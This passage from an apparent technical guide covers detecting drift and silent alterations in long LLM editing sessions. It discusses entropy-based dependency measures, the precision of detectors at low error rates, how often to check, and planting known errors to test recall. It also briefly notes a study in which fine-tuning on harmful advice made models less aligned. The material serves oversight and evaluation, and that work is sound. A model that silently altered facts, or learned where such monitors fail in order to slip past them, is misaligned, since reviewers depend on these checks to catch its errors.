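The last type of detector ignores what the messages claim and measures how they depend on one another. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, propose two such measures. The first, *closure*, asks whether the text that one stage sends is the text that the next stage receives. The second, *contribution*, asks how much a message helps to predict what comes next. Let $S$ be the user's last message, $A$ the model's reply and $S'$ the user's next message. Contribution is

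$$\varepsilon_A = 1 - \frac{H(S' \mid S, A)}{H(S' \mid S)},$$

where $H$ is again entropy, here the uncertainty about the next message. If that uncertainty is 2 bits given the user's last message alone, and 1.5 bits once the reply is known too, the reply contributes 25%. A fall over the session would suggest that the two sides had stopped responding to each other.

The team calculated these measures for 58 conversations between a person and a model, eight between models and 2,171 between people. In the conversations that involved models, swapping each message for one from another turn lowered contribution by a median of 87% to 92%, so the measure does detect the link between a message and what follows it. But in the 58 conversations between a person and a model, contribution was distinguishable from chance for the model's side in only 25 and for the user's side in only 36. The same person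 also wrote the user's messages in all 58.

Hafez and colleagues say they did not evaluate an alarm threshold, detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay. The calculation also sorts messages into broad groups, so it would probably put a draft that says Leeds in the same group as one that says York. Closure looks more useful for the problems in this field because it could compare a session before compaction with what the model receives afterwards. Testing that requires a log of both versions, which these conversations lacked.

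*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that none of the studies it cites on declining accuracy in long conversations calibrates a detector with a controlled false-alarm rate.

### Why most alarms can be false

The false-alarm rate matters a great deal because most details in a draft are correct. Suppose a long session mentions names and numbers 1,000 times and the model has altered 1% of them. A detector that catches 90% of alterations and wrongly flags 5% of correct mentions would raise 9 real alarms and about 50 false ones ($990 \times 0.05 = 49.5$), so only about 15% of its alarms would be real.

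In general, if a share $b$ of the mentions is wrong, the recall is $r$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}.$$

The table keeps recall at 90%.

| Share of mentions altered | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |

As models improve, a larger share of a detector's alarms are false. If the rate of alterations drops from 1% to 0.1%, the share of the same detector's alarms that are real falls from one in seven to one in fifty. Raising recall to 100% would hardly help, because the false alarms come from the correct mentions. ConStory-Bench's scores have the same problem, since two false reports per hundred stories would make up over a fifth of GPT-5's total.

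A detector with 15% precision can still be worth using. A person who checks its 58 or 59 alarms, instead of all 1,000 mentions, finds nine of the ten errors. But the software should not correct the text automatically, because it would change five right values for every wrong one it fixed. Reviewers also need to see the two conflicting passages side by side, because after 20 false alarms in a row it is tempting to dismiss the next one without looking.

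A second detector can filter the first one's alarms. If it had the same accuracy and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about eight real alarms and two or three false ones would remain, and precision would rise to 77%. Two judge models may well make the same mistakes, though, so a rule followed by a judge is a better pair. For the grant report, the exact match against the record should come first because its false alarms are mostly unlisted variants such as "Ms Kowalczyk", which only need to be added to the record once.

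### How often to check

In DELEGATE-52, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had a large drop by interaction 20. If the risk were the same at every interaction, it would be roughly 2.4% each time, and ten interactions in a row would pass without a large drop 78% of the time.

How often to check depends on what a check costs and how much work a failure destroys. Suppose a check takes $c$ minutes, each edit has a chance $p$ of a large failure, and redoing one edit takes $w$ minutes. With a check after every $n$ edits, a failure spoils on average $(n+1)/2$ edits before anyone notices. The cost per edit is therefore about

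$$\frac{c}{n} + p\,w\,\frac{n+1}{2},$$

which is lowest when $n = \sqrt{2c/(pw)}$. The table assumes that a manual check and a repeated edit each take ten minutes, and estimates the risks from the drops that Laban and colleagues measured.

| Model | Risk per edit | Best interval between checks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 9 edits |
| GPT 5.4 | 3.9% | 7 edits |
| GPT 4o | 15% | 4 edits |

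The best interval between checks shrinks more slowly than the risk rises. A model six times as risky needs checking only about two and a half times as often. Making checks faster by some factor shortens the interval as much as raising the risk by that factor, so automation can shorten it a great deal. If a program compares the two versions in six seconds, it is best to check after every edit, even for Gemini.

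The formula applies only if the user has saved copies and discovering a problem late wastes nothing but time. Neither condition holds once the report has gone to the funder. An assessor should therefore also run a full check after every compaction and before any step that can't be undone, even if the last check was recent.

### Testing a detector with planted changes

An assessor can measure recall and false alarms on the session's own material by planting errors, as Li and colleagues did. The test starts from drafts that a person has already checked against the record:

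1. Copy the drafts and plant one known change in each copy, such as a swapped digit, a similar surname, a return to Leeds, a missing "perhaps" or an amount in pounds.
2. Keep some copies unchanged, and give others only harmless changes, such as "Ms Kowalczyk" or "about 300 participants".
3. Run the detector on all the copies without telling it which is which.
4. Count the planted changes it catches, separately for each type, and its alarms on the clean and harmless copies.

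Counting detections by type of change matters because a detector could catch every swapped digit, miss every lost hedge, and still have a respectable average. The harmless copies matter because a detector that flags every difference, harmless or not, would catch every planted change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar control, in which models were trained on harmful advice and on correct advice. Only the harmful advice made the models less aligned on self-interest.

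Planting changes in different amounts tests whether a score is proportional to the damage. Laban and colleagues removed known numbers of blocks from their documents and checked that the score fell accordingly. If deleting a tenth of a budget table lowers the score by half, the score exaggerates that kind of damage.

Measuring the false-alarm rate takes a larger sample than measuring recall. If a detector catches 54 of 60 planted changes, its true recall is probably between 80% and 95%, which is precise enough for most purposes. But to show that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, the assessor needs about 300 correct mentions with no false alarms. Correct mentions are easy to collect because every checked draft contains many.

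Errors planted to test a detector are useful only if they resemble real ones. A model told to write a contradiction may make it more obvious than one it would produce by accident, so past mistakes from real sessions are the best source. The mix of error types also has to match the model, since weaker models mostly delete content and stronger ones mostly alter it. The detector needs a new test whenever the session's model changes.
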